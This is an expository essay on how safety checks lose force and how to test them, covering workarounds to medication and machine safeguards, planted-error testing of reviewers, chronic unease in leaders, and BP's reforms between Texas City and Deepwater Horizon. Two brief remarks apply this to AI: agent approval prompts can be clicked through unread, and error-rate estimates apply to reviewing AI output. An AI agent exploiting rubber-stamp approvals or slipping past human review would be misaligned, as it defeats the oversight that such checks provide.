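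People find ways around such systems when they obstruct the work. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes, including unreadable labels, dead batteries and missing wristbands. Some nurses kept copies of patients' bar codes on carts or doorframes and scanned those, so the software recorded a correct identification even though nobody had checked who the patient was. Factory workers also bypass safeguards. A 2006 survey by the federation of German industrial accident insurers (HVBG) estimated that workers had disabled about 37 percent of the protective devices on metalworking machines, either permanently or temporarily.

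False alarms give people a good reason to disregard a safety check. Suppose an interlock stops a machine for a real danger once in 5,000 cycles and needlessly once in 50. In 10,000 cycles, operators see about two useful stops and 200 needless ones, so 99 percent of the stops are needless. A sensor that tripped needlessly only once in 5,000 cycles would make half the stops useful and do more for safety than threatening the operators.

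A bypassed interlock can be worse than none, because other people still rely on it. An engineer may remove a manual check, assuming the interlock has replaced it, and a maintenance worker may reach into a machine that he believes cannot start. Some bypasses are necessary, for instance during repairs or in an emergency when waiting would do more harm. In these cases, the machine should require a key held by someone outside the crew, show a visible warning while the bypass is on, and restore the protection automatically after a set time.

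People can often dismiss a software warning with a single click, and many approval prompts for AI agents work the same way. Because the person can click without looking, such a check is in practice closer to a signature than to the interlock it resembles.

### Designing a check and noticing when it is empty

The most useful change to a spoken or written check is to ask for an answer that the person can get only from the thing being checked. For the pressurization item, "automatic, landing altitude 300 feet" is much harder to say from habit than "set". Dismukes and Berman add that when an item covers several components, the checklist should specify a response for each. Asking for a reading, a serial number or the name of the patient's allergy works the same way. A crew can still learn to recite a value that never changes, so the best values to ask for are those that vary from job to job.

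The check should also come at a natural pause, after the work it covers and before a step that nobody can undo. Dismukes and Berman suggest that airlines look for points where pilots have to remember a task while handling interruptions, and move that task elsewhere. If a job has no such pause, managers have to create one and accept the delay.

Designers should also keep the number of checks small. They should state the harm each item prevents and remove any item that prevents none. When two people perform a check, the second should not see the first person's result. The junior of the two should have a set phrase for stopping the work, so that speaking up doesn't feel like a personal challenge. An interlock makes sense where the harm is severe and a sensor can reliably detect the condition. Someone should test it on the real equipment before anyone relies on it.

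Supervisors can often spot empty performance by watching for people who answer before the reader has finished the item or who give the same word to every question. Timestamped records can also reveal it. A team that completes 19 items in 20 seconds cannot have discussed them, and a nurse who signs for 12 double-checks in one minute has probably saved up the signatures.

Corrections are another good indicator. Suppose that nurses prepare 2 percent of doses wrongly and that a working double-check catches half of these errors. A thousand checks should produce about ten corrections, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 20,000 (e^−10). A ward that reports none therefore either prepares medicines unusually well, fails to log its corrections or performs the check emptily. Watching 50 checks would help to identify the reason.

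## Testing reviewers with planted errors and blind re-checks

When a check reports no errors, managers can test whether it still works by planting known errors in the work and seeing whether the check finds them. This matters most for checks that rarely find anything, because people get worse at noticing an error when they seldom see one.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated it with a simulated search task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

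Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*) slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. About 0.3 percent of patients screened there had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, in which half of the cases were cancers, and missed 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment, so rarity was not the only difference, but one would expect them to take more care with apparently real patients.

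People may miss rare targets because rarity makes them less able to tell a target from its surroundings, or because it makes them demand more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the evidence people demand, but no reliable change in their ability to distinguish targets. The smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which suggests publication bias, so the average shift is probably too high. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributed the misses mainly to wandering attention.

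Job experience does little to correct either problem. If one item in 300 is faulty, a reviewer who passes everything is right 99.7 percent of the time and may never hear about the errors that got through. Feedback after every item doesn't help either. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that gave such feedback, probably because the feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find.

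### What improves detection

Wolfe and other researchers later tried seven countermeasures, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, was to insert short bursts of images in which targets were common and tell people after each image whether they had been right. People then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, but they also raised more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) notes that the benefit of a burst fades within a few dozen images.

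Spreading the planted targets through the work avoids this problem. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a T or an O among similar shapes. The researchers added 50 displays with a planted target to 150 ordinary ones, and 80 percent of the planted targets were the same letter. In the ordinary displays, students' detection of that letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent. Their detection of the other letter rose from 66.9 to 69.9 percent, which could be chance. In another version, students got no better at detecting a letter that the researchers never planted.

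Chen and Howe compared planted targets with double reading, in which two people check every image. To keep the workload equal, they had one person check each image and filled the time saved with planted targets, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4 to 44 percent. When the targets were tumor-like shapes, people in the planted-target condition found more of them than under double reading but also raised more false alarms, and they were not convincingly better at telling targets from non-targets. The experiment used only seven pairs of initial readers, none of them radiologists. Becker and colleagues saw no rise in false alarms, but their students almost never raised one, so their task was a poor test of whether planted targets increase them.

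Planted errors are therefore worth using to improve detection where a false alarm wastes a few minutes and a miss could kill people. But improving detection takes far more planted errors than measuring it. The 100 mammograms that Evans and colleagues added were enough to estimate a miss rate, but they raised the share of cancers only to about 1 percent, too little to change how the radiologists searched.

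### Threat image projection in baggage screening

Airports routinely test screeners with planted errors. In threat image projection, software superimposes a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb on the X-ray of a real passenger's belongings. The screener decides as usual whether to report a threat. If she does, the system immediately reveals that the image was artificial. It records every hit and miss. At many airports under European Union rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take remedial training and pass a test before returning to work.

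*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88 percent at one European airport. The researchers had 51 screeners rate 600 of the projected images. After they adjusted for oversampling missed images, 34 percent of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene. Some weapons appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, while others lay where no attacker would hide them. These problems affected 65 percent of the images projected onto loose items in a tray but 8 percent of those projected onto bags.

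The researchers argue that the system still serves its purpose, since screeners found two-thirds of the images realistic. That is a reasonable argument about keeping screeners alert, but the 88 percent hit rate may overstate how well they detect real weapons. An airport could check this by reporting the hit rate for realistic images separately.

There is little evidence on whether the system improves detection. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that had adopted it compared with those that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. Governments classify most of the performance data, so outsiders cannot tell how large the benefit is or which settings work best.

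### Covert tests at US airports

Projected images test only the person at the screen. Covert tests also check the machines and procedures, because undercover staff try to carry guns or simulated explosives through the checkpoint. *TSA Failures Point to Need for Private Airport Security* (Inserra, 2015) cites a 2015 ABC News report that Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners failed to stop the testers in 67 of 70 attempts. After another round in 2017, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quoted a source familiar with the classified report, who said a failure rate of 80 percent was "in the ballpark".

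These results do not mean that the checkpoints would miss 95 percent of ordinary weapons. According to ABC News, TSA officials told Congress and the public in 2013 that the testers know the screening procedures and often make the tests as hard as they can. The results are also not directly comparable with the 88 percent hit rate in Europe, where screeners expect projected images as part of the job. But they show why a high score on projected images is not enough to conclude that the whole checkpoint works well. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the Homeland Security inspector general, whose staff tested eight airports, blamed technology and procedures as well as human error and found "layers of security simply missing".

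Covert tests also do not fix the weaknesses they find. According to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, the inspector general said that the 2015 results had not surprised TSA, because its own covert tests had shown similar failures. Four years later, *Aviation Security*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, concluded that TSA had improved its testing but still needed to address the vulnerabilities.

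### Blind tests in Houston's crime laboratory

Accredited forensic laboratories must give their analysts regular proficiency tests, but analysts usually know when they are being tested. In a 1977 national study, laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on announced ones, both missing matches and reporting false ones (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). Gujarat's pollution auditors also did badly on back-checks they did not expect.

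The Houston Forensic Science Center began planting disguised test cases in 2015. A quality division separate from the laboratory sections invents a suspect, obtains a real police case number and packages the evidence as the police would. For a drunk-driving case, it buys blood with a known alcohol content. By 2018 the center aimed to plant cases equal to 5 percent of each section's monthly work. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a program needs at least two full-time staff.

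By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 test cases, all satisfactorily, and recognized 51 of them as tests. In another 40, firearms examiners knew they were in a blind re-check. The remaining 810 disguised cases had no recorded failures, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 270 (the 95 percent upper limit). But the standard for "satisfactory" was lenient. In one case, an analyst captured only part of the text messages on a phone. In another, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting a fingerprint examination. The laboratory changed its procedures after both cases.

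*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) found a different weakness, which was frequent inconclusive answers. In 51 disguised cases, examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun had fired them. They never declared a false match or wrongly ruled out a true one, but they called 31 percent of the true matches and 74 percent of the non-matches inconclusive. The laboratory does not count these answers as errors, and it had made many of the comparisons difficult on purpose. Announced tests rarely reveal this weakness, because their expected answers are usually a clear yes or no. A detection rate should therefore count an inconclusive answer as an error not found.

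### Calculating how many errors escape

Suppose a reviewer checks 600 maintenance records in three months, and the quality office secretly adds 20 records with known errors. The reviewer finds 14 of them, a detection rate of 70 percent. Because 20 is a small number, the true rate could be quite different. One standard way to calculate the range, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

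where p is the share found, n is the number planted and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. Here it runs from about 48 to 85 percent. Planting more errors narrows it, but slowly.

| Planted | Found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% |
| 50 | 35 | 56% to 81% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 200 | 140 | 63% to 76% |

The office knows only how many real errors the reviewer caught. If he caught seven in the same period, it divides 7 by 0.7 to estimate that there were ten, so about three escaped. If it uses the ends of the interval instead of 0.7, the number that escaped could be from about one to eight. The same calculation works for people who review the output of an AI system.

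All of this assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, an assumption that a blind re-review does not need. The office draws a random 200 of the 593 real records that the reviewer passed and gives them to a second reviewer, who does not know the first one's verdicts. The office also mixes in some records that the first reviewer rejected, so that the second cannot assume they all passed. If the second reviewer finds one error among the 200, the office multiplies by 593/200 and again estimates that the first reviewer missed about three.

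This second estimate is much less precise. One error in 200 is consistent with anything from almost none to about 16 in the 593. She will also miss some errors. If she finds 70 percent of the errors, the estimate rises from three to about four, and it will still be too low if she shares the first reviewer's blind spots. The office can narrow the range by pooling results from several quarters. If the reviewer then finds 90 percent of the planted errors but, judging by the re-reviews, only half of the real ones, the planted errors are too easy.

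The second reviewer must not know how a case turned out. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of the share of cancers missed at an earlier screening range from 10 to 35 percent, depending partly on whether the person re-reading the old image knows that cancer appeared later. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* reports that, in a Dutch screening program, re-reviewers judged that radiologists had missed about 24 percent of the 1,446 cancers found between screenings. Such cases cover only errors that surface later, so they can supplement a random sample but not replace it.

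### Limits and safeguards

People can plant only faults they have thought of, and the experiment with the two letters suggests that planting one kind of fault does not help reviewers find another. The office should take new examples from real errors that reviewers missed, ask outsiders to invent others, and report a separate detection rate for each kind.

Reviewers also learn to recognize planted cases. Houston's analysts spotted handwriting too neat for a police officer, and fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would hold it. The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for correctly identifying a test and charges them one dollar for a wrong guess. It uses their reasons to make later tests harder to recognize. The gift card encourages analysts to report the tests they recognize, so the laboratory can leave those cases out of the calculation, but it may also encourage them to hunt for tests.

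Using the results to punish people would destroy that cooperation and would often be unfair. A reviewer who finds 80 percent of errors on average will still find 14 or fewer out of 20 about one time in five. A low score should first lead to more testing and to questions about workload, equipment and instructions. Extra training is a fair response if the low score persists.

A planted fault must never reach live use. Evans and colleagues gave their mammograms fictitious identities and blocked them from official reports. Houston keeps its test DNA profiles out of the national database and tells the police officer whose name appears on a request that the case is a test. Someone other than the reviewer should keep a list of planted items and remove each one after the reviewer's decision, caught or not. If one is missing, its batch should not go forward until someone finds it. If a missed fault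 could not be removed in time, as with a defective part that mechanics might install, the office should plant it in a copy or a simulator instead. The answer key can also be wrong. Houston's quality division once contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both.

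## Keeping leaders uneasy when results are good

Planted errors can show a manager that a check has stopped working, but only if the manager thinks the check is worth testing. Good results make that less likely. Flin (2018), in *Enhancing Safety Performance*, cites a study of major corporate crises in which boards tended to ask fewer questions when things were going well. Safety researchers call the opposite attitude chronic unease, a wariness about risk that persists when results are good.

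### What chronic unease consists of

The idea goes back to the organizational psychologist Karl Weick, who wrote in 1987 that reliable work needs a "chronic suspicion that small deviations may enlarge". He was discussing the Alexander L. Kielland, a Norwegian oil platform that had capsized in 1980. The psychologist James Reason introduced the term "chronic unease" in 1997. He thought long periods without accidents lead people to "forget to be afraid".

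Neither of them defined the attitude precisely enough to measure it. Fruhen, Flin and McLeod (2014), in *Chronic unease for safety in managers*, searched the literature, found only nine articles that described it, and drew five components from them:

- Pessimism is the expectation that things will go wrong.
- Propensity to worry is a tendency to react emotionally to possible failure.
- Vigilance is the ability to stay alert to signals over long periods.
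- Requisite imagination is skill at anticipating what might go wrong.
- Flexible thinking means approaching a problem from several angles and questioning assumptions.

Fruhen and Flin (2016), in *‘Chronic unease’ for safety in senior managers*, interviewed 27 senior managers from energy companies and coded the transcripts to see whether the managers showed these components. Flexible thinking came up most often and requisite imagination least. The managers described unease as good for safety, mixed for their teams, and bad for the business and for themselves, but nobody compared these impressions with safety records. No standard questionnaire seems to have followed, so a company has no established way to tell whether its leaders have become more uneasy.

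Unease helps only up to a point, because a manager consumed by worry makes poor decisions. Flin suggests that a moderate amount works best, but she bases this on an older theory of stress and decision-making, not on measurements of managers. She also points out that extreme anxiety can mean that a manager is unsuited to the job or that the risks really are out of control. A company should therefore check the risks before it treats the manager as the problem.

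It is still unclear whether unease can be produced on purpose. The British rail safety body RSSB, in *Developing Chronic Unease in Senior Leadership*, tells leaders they can develop it. Flin is more cautious and thinks it may matter more for choosing managers than for training them. Fruhen, Mearns and colleagues (2014), in *Skills, knowledge and senior managers' demonstrations of safety commitment*, found that managers who considered more issues and sources of information when solving a problem also showed more commitment to safety, but those who knew more about safety did not. This is only a correlation, but it suggests training managers to think flexibly rather than teaching them more facts about hazards.

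Fear alone probably fades. Business pilots skipped their control checks about as often in 2015 as they had before the crash at Bedford. The US Navy's submarine safety program tries to renew that fear every year by playing a recording of a submarine's last moments, but nobody appears to have measured the effect.

### The five principles and where they came from

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseeable ways and are so tightly linked that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for exceptions among US Navy aircraft carriers, US air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. They called these high-reliability organizations, meaning that they have far fewer accidents than the complexity of their hazardous work would suggest.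 Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed the findings into five principles.

| Principle | What it asks of people | A practice from the original cases |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat small errors as warnings | Carrier officers grade every landing, including the safe ones |
| Reluctance to simplify | Distrust easy explanations | At Diablo Canyon, several departments review a change to a procedure |
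| Sensitivity to operations | Know what is happening now | In heavy traffic, other controllers stand behind a colleague as extra eyes |
| Commitment to resilience | Prepare to contain errors that nobody foresaw | Crews train continuously, including for unexpected problems |
| Deference to expertise | Let whoever knows most decide | The lowest-ranking sailor on a flight deck can abort a landing |

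The last principle applies only some of the time. Roberts reports in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that in emergencies and at busy times, decisions moved to the people with the most expertise, while routine decisions followed the hierarchy. Of the principles, preoccupation with failure is closest to chronic unease. Traficom, Finland's transport agency, summarizes them in *Organizing for Reliable Work*. It describes people who "assume that each day will be a bad day" and admits that this state is hard to sustain.

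### Results of high-reliability programs in hospitals

Hospitals have made the most deliberate attempt to copy the principles. Their guidance includes the framework in *High-Reliability Health Care* (Chassin and Loeb, 2013), developed at the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven studies published since 2016 and concluded that the programs are associated with better patient safety. However, the review did not assess the quality of the studies, and the better-designed ones are less encouraging.

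The best comparison in the review comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where 18 facilities started a program before the other 121. Staff at the 18 reported more safety events, and their openness about errors improved more. The rate of serious events did not differ between the two groups. The rate of less serious harm rose slightly at the 18 and fell at the others, perhaps because staff with a program reported more of it.

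Results look better in studies without a comparison group. At 32 children's hospitals, serious events fell by 32 percent in three years, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient days. At one veterans' hospital, reports of minor events rose by more than half and near misses that could have caused serious harm fell by 60 percent, but serious events did not change. Morales and colleagues count this hospital among the successes in reducing serious events in their discussion, although their table records no change.

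In *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021) scored 25 children's hospital organizations on high-reliability practices, with a separate score for leadership, and compared the scores with harm to patients. Organizations with a higher score for safety culture had less harm, but neither the leadership score nor the overall score was clearly linked to harm. The result for culture may also be chance, because at least one of four independent tests would look significant about 19 percent of the time even if none of the scores mattered.

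Better survey answers also don't necessarily mean fewer injuries. Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2025) studied 124 veterans' facilities in *Exploring the impact of high reliability organization implementation on patient handling injury*. They found that staff gave slightly higher ratings where the high reliability program had run longest (3.83 out of 5, against 3.75 elsewhere), but were no less likely to hurt themselves lifting and moving patients. This was a harsh test, because the programs focused on patients, not on lifting.

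Hospital programs can therefore get people to report more, which is useful in itself. They may also reduce serious harm. Serious events are rare enough that a modest benefit might not have shown up in data from the 18 facilities.

### Devices for keeping leaders uneasy

An organization can adopt some narrower devices without changing its whole culture. In a pre-mortem, the leader asks the team to imagine that a plan awaiting approval has failed badly. Each person writes down possible reasons alone before the group hears them all, so people can raise doubts without seeming disloyal. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010), Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had students assess a plan for handling a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. The experiment did not test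 whether they judged the plan more accurately. The exercise can also easily become a formality unless someone takes responsibility for each plausible reason and has to report what they did about it.

An appointed dissenter, or devil's advocate, argues against a proposal regardless of her own view. A meta-analysis by Schwenk (1990), *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, found that this led to better decisions than relying on one expert's recommendation. Real disagreement works better. For *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Groups with a member who preferred another option were less prone to look only for information that supported their choice, and appointing a devil's advocate helped less. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and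 Rogers, 2001) similarly found that a genuine dissenter led groups to more and better solutions.

Colleagues can easily discount objections from someone assigned to make them. A leader should therefore collect written views before a meeting, invite someone who disagrees, and appoint a dissenter only if there is no such person. These experiments were short exercises that put nobody's career at risk, so they do not show how much protection a real dissenter needs.

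The argument for making the advocate of a launch or a start-up prove that it is safe rests on cases such as the eve of the Challenger launch, when the engineers who objected had to prove that it was unsafe. No study seems to have isolated the effect of putting this duty on the advocate. An independent engineer can list the required evidence before the review, with approval withheld if any item is missing. The advocate will still look for favorable evidence, as happened with the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft, so somebody else has to be able to test that evidence.

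Leaders can also reward people who bring bad news. *Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) describes a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship diverted its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day officers commended him at a ceremony. This is an anecdote, but the hospital results support the point that organizations can increase reporting. Paying a fixed sum per report would probably bring in trivial reports, and a bonus for low incident counts encourages people not to report incidents.

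Stop-work authority lets any worker halt a job that looks unsafe. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains why it suits aircraft carriers. Sailors have to act too fast to consult anyone, the conditions for aborting a landing are simple, and sailors can only call off a landing, not order one. The authority is harder to use in a chemical plant, where stopping suddenly can create a new hazard. No controlled study appears to have measured its effect on accidents. The title of a 2018 study by Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, *"We can stop work, but then nothing gets done"*, describes the main obstacle. Managers should count the stoppages and find out what later happened to the people who called them. If a large site has no stoppages in a year, it is more likely that workers are reluctant to call them than that the site has no hazards.

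Leaders can uncover drift by asking better questions when they visit a site. Fruhen, in *How to Manage Risks with Chronic Unease*, imagines air traffic controllers telling their supervisor that they no longer restrict arrivals when bad weather is forecast but wait until visibility drops, because forecasts are often wrong. An uneasy supervisor would ask how long they had been doing this, where the arriving aircraft would wait, and why nobody had mentioned it before, whereas a complacent one would accept it as experience.

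But visits can do harm if nothing comes of them. In *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (2015), Tucker and Singer randomly selected hospitals for an 18-month program in which senior managers watched frontline work and asked staff what needed fixing. On average, performance got worse. Units did better if they chose problems that were easy to solve, or if a senior manager was responsible for making sure they were solved. Leaders who publicly ask staff a question should therefore come back to them with an answer.

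### The critics and their replies

The most common criticism of high-reliability theory is that researchers chose organizations because they were already safe. Suppose 1,000 plants each have a 1 percent chance of a major accident every year. After 20 years, about 820 will have clean records (0.99^20), even though they are no better run than the rest. A researcher who studied three of the plants with clean records would find many careful habits, but the plants that had accidents might have the same ones.

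Roberts, a founder of the field, concedes that most of its research still selects organizations in this way. She adds that the Berkeley team knew little of the organizations' history and so probably did not recognize practices that no longer served a purpose. She retells an apocryphal story about a US Army gun crew in which one soldier always stood to the side with his fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a veteran of the First World War explained that the soldier in that position was meant to hold the horses. One can answer the charge of selection by defining these organizations by the demands on them instead of by their record. Roberts cites a 1993 list by her colleague Gene Rochlin, which includes having to stay safe to be allowed to operate and being unable to learn by trial and error. This solves the problem of definition but does not show which practices prevent accidents.

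The effects of culture are also hard to separate from those of engineering and money. The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, but these figures are not adjusted for changes in fleet size or flying hours. Dulac and colleagues point out that the Navy also introduced angled flight decks, steam catapults and mirror landing systems over the carriers' history. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake.

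Dulac and colleagues go further and argue that the original cases do not answer Perrow. The carriers operated in peacetime, when safety hardly conflicted with the mission and a captain could delay flights in bad weather. The people in these organizations also understood almost all the technical aspects of their work, whereas NASA had studied the shuttle's foam for two decades without fully understanding it. In a system with such gaps in knowledge, people who each do their job reliably can still cause an accident together.

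The carrier researchers Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) saw their subject differently. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* reports that nobody on or off the ship could know every task needed to fly its aircraft safely, and it describes severe tension between safety and efficiency. Both sides have a point, because coordinating thousands of people on a crowded ship is a different problem from not knowing how a material will behave. The carrier studies are a better guide for organizations whose problem is coordination. Even the critics accept that carriers have a very strong safety culture and that others should copy much of it.

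Weick worries that people now use "high reliability" as a marketing label, and that organizations that earn it feel free to move on to other things. If they do, a program meant to prevent complacency could make them complacent.

### Why unease needs the other remedies

Being alert to problems changes little without the authority to act on them. The engineers who worried before each shuttle loss lacked the power to stop the work or get the data they needed, and even NASA's technical authorities felt ignored for much of the Starliner mission.

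Unease matters more in the people who already have that power, but mainly because the other remedies won't work without it. An uneasy executive with no independent source of facts can only ask the project team whether everything is all right. But even with an excellent technical authority in place, a complacent executive can let its budget shrink or ignore an audit. Unease also depends on individuals, so it can be lost when they change jobs.

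The other remedies can in turn keep leaders uneasy by giving them regular bad news, even when there are no accidents. For example, a board might learn from a quarterly report that reviewers missed six of 20 planted errors, that 40 waivers have expired and that two crews skip a required check. The board then has specific reasons to worry and knows whom to ask about each one.

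## How BP's reforms decayed between Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

In January 2007 the British oil company BP said it would adopt all ten recommendations of an outside panel that had studied its US refineries after an explosion killed 15 people. In April 2010 a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 more. Between those dates, BP spent heavily on its reforms, hired a monitor and wrote a new management system, but very little of this affected the decisions that led to the second disaster.

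### The Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a 170-foot tower that separated light hydrocarbons from heavier ones. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the US Chemical Safety Board's final report on the accident, found that they pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower's gauge could measure only the bottom nine feet, and its calibration was wrong. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, it showed 7.9 feet of liquid and falling, while the tower held 158 feet. The liquid overflowed, forced open the relief valves and spouted from a 1950s vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapor. The blast killed 15 contract workers in and around nearby trailers and injured 180 people.

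The written procedure called for about 6.5 feet of liquid in the tower. In 15 of the last 19 start-ups, operators filled the tower past the range of the gauge because too little liquid could damage the furnace. Only one of the 19 stayed within the limits for both level and pressure. The control system recorded all of this, but managers investigated none of the earlier start-ups and still certified the procedure as up to date every year.

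BP judged the Texas City refinery's safety mainly by its rate of personal injuries, which was very low. The rate counted a death as one injury, and it could not reveal a faulty gauge or a badly designed vent. After incidents at BP's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, the British safety regulator had told the company that such rates do not measure the risk of a major accident, but BP kept using them. Three people died at Texas City in 2004, but BP raised the site's bonuses, and its executives decided against intervening further because the injury rate had improved. They also asked for a 25 percent budget cut for 2005, and the refinery's manager got less than half of it restored. Eight days before the explosion, the refinery's safety plan warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

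### What BP promised

In August 2005 the Chemical Safety Board asked BP to convene an independent panel, the first urgent recommendation in the agency's eight-year history. James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, led it. Its 11 members included Frank Bowman, the former director of Naval Reactors, and Nancy Leveson, whose group at MIT had simulated NASA's technical authority. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, made these recommendations:

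1. Directors and executives should lead on process safety and set goals for it.
2. BP should create one comprehensive system for finding and reducing process risks at its US refineries.
3. Everyone from executives to contractors should know enough about process safety.
4. Each refinery should develop a trusting and open safety culture.
5. Managers at every level should have clear duties in process safety and answer for them.
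6. Refinery managers should get better coordinated expert support.
7. BP should track leading indicators, such as overdue inspections, as well as lagging ones, such as leaks.
8. BP should set up an effective system of process safety audits.
9. The board of directors should follow progress and, for at least five years, employ an independent monitor who reports to it annually.
10. BP should become a recognized industry leader in process safety.

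Most of these recommendations would have the people already in charge know more, care more and measure better. The eighth and ninth could add a second source of facts. As worded, none gives anyone outside the management line the power to stop unsafe work, although the panel did praise BP for creating an engineering authority at each refinery.

Convenience Store News reported that BP said it would adopt the recommendations. BP chose a panel member, Duane Wilson, as the monitor. Control Engineering's *Texas City refinery accident investigation* reported spending of $1.7 billion, which BP described as its yearly average for US refineries from 2007 to 2010. In 2008 BP began introducing its Operating Management System, a common set of requirements for how each site should assess risks, maintain equipment, supervise contractors and correct problems. Sites compared their practice with these requirements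 and planned how to close the gaps.

The Baker panel foresaw two of the difficulties. It found that BP's headquarters had already sent the refineries so many well-meant programs that the "initiative overload" might itself have harmed safety. The panel also expected commitment to fade and warned BP not to let the reforms slip when profits fell or managers changed. BP's chief executive, John Browne, had announced the week before the panel reported that he would leave early.

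The panel had a mandate to examine only five refineries. It urged other companies to apply its findings to themselves, but it had no authority to examine BP's drilling business, which handled the same flammable substances under higher pressure.

### What BP delivered at the refineries

The workplace regulator OSHA had fined BP $21 million over the explosion and given it four years to correct the violations. In October 2009 OSHA proposed another $87.4 million in penalties at Texas City, its largest total to that point, for 270 failures to correct earlier violations and 439 new willful ones. OSHA could count each instance separately, so these counts are higher than the number of distinct problems. BP maintained that it had complied with its 2005 settlement, but in 2010 it agreed to pay $50.6 million for the uncorrected hazards and to spend at least $500 million more on the refinery. Four more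 workers had died there in separate accidents since 2005.

OSHA also returned to BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in 2009. Inspectors found that BP had made the specific corrections it had agreed to two years earlier, but they also found numerous violations in other parts of the plant that the agreement did not cover. The people making the corrections had apparently not asked where else the same hazards might exist.

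The Chemical Safety Board made 26 recommendations after Texas City and has closed 25 of them successfully, according to the agency's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. Four of the 26 went to BP's directors, but by April 2010 the agency had closed only the one that asked for the Baker panel. It closed the other three, on safety indicators, incident reporting and a director with process safety expertise, between 2013 and 2016. BP probably acted before these dates, because the agency waits for evidence before it closes a recommendation.

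BP's refinery reforms were real but incomplete. The unfinished work might have explained another disaster at a refinery, but much of the reform had never applied to the well that Deepwater Horizon was drilling.

### Why little of it reached the Macondo well

BP hired the Deepwater Horizon, a floating rig owned by the contractor Transocean, to drill the Macondo well off Louisiana. On the night of April 20, 2010, oil and gas rushed up the well and exploded on the rig. Eleven workers died, the rig sank two days later, and the well leaked for 87 days.

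BP had introduced the Operating Management System in its Gulf of Mexico business in 2008, earlier than in most of the company. But on a contractor's rig, BP relied on the contractor's safety system, and a short "bridging document" was supposed to connect it to BP's own. The Chemical Safety Board's Macondo reports (2014 and 2016) found that this document covered six personal safety topics, such as the height at which workers needed fall protection, but not loss of well control. BP therefore demanded less process safety from rigs it hired than from rigs it owned, although a blowout is equally dangerous on either. The monitor could not point this out because his job was to track the refineries.

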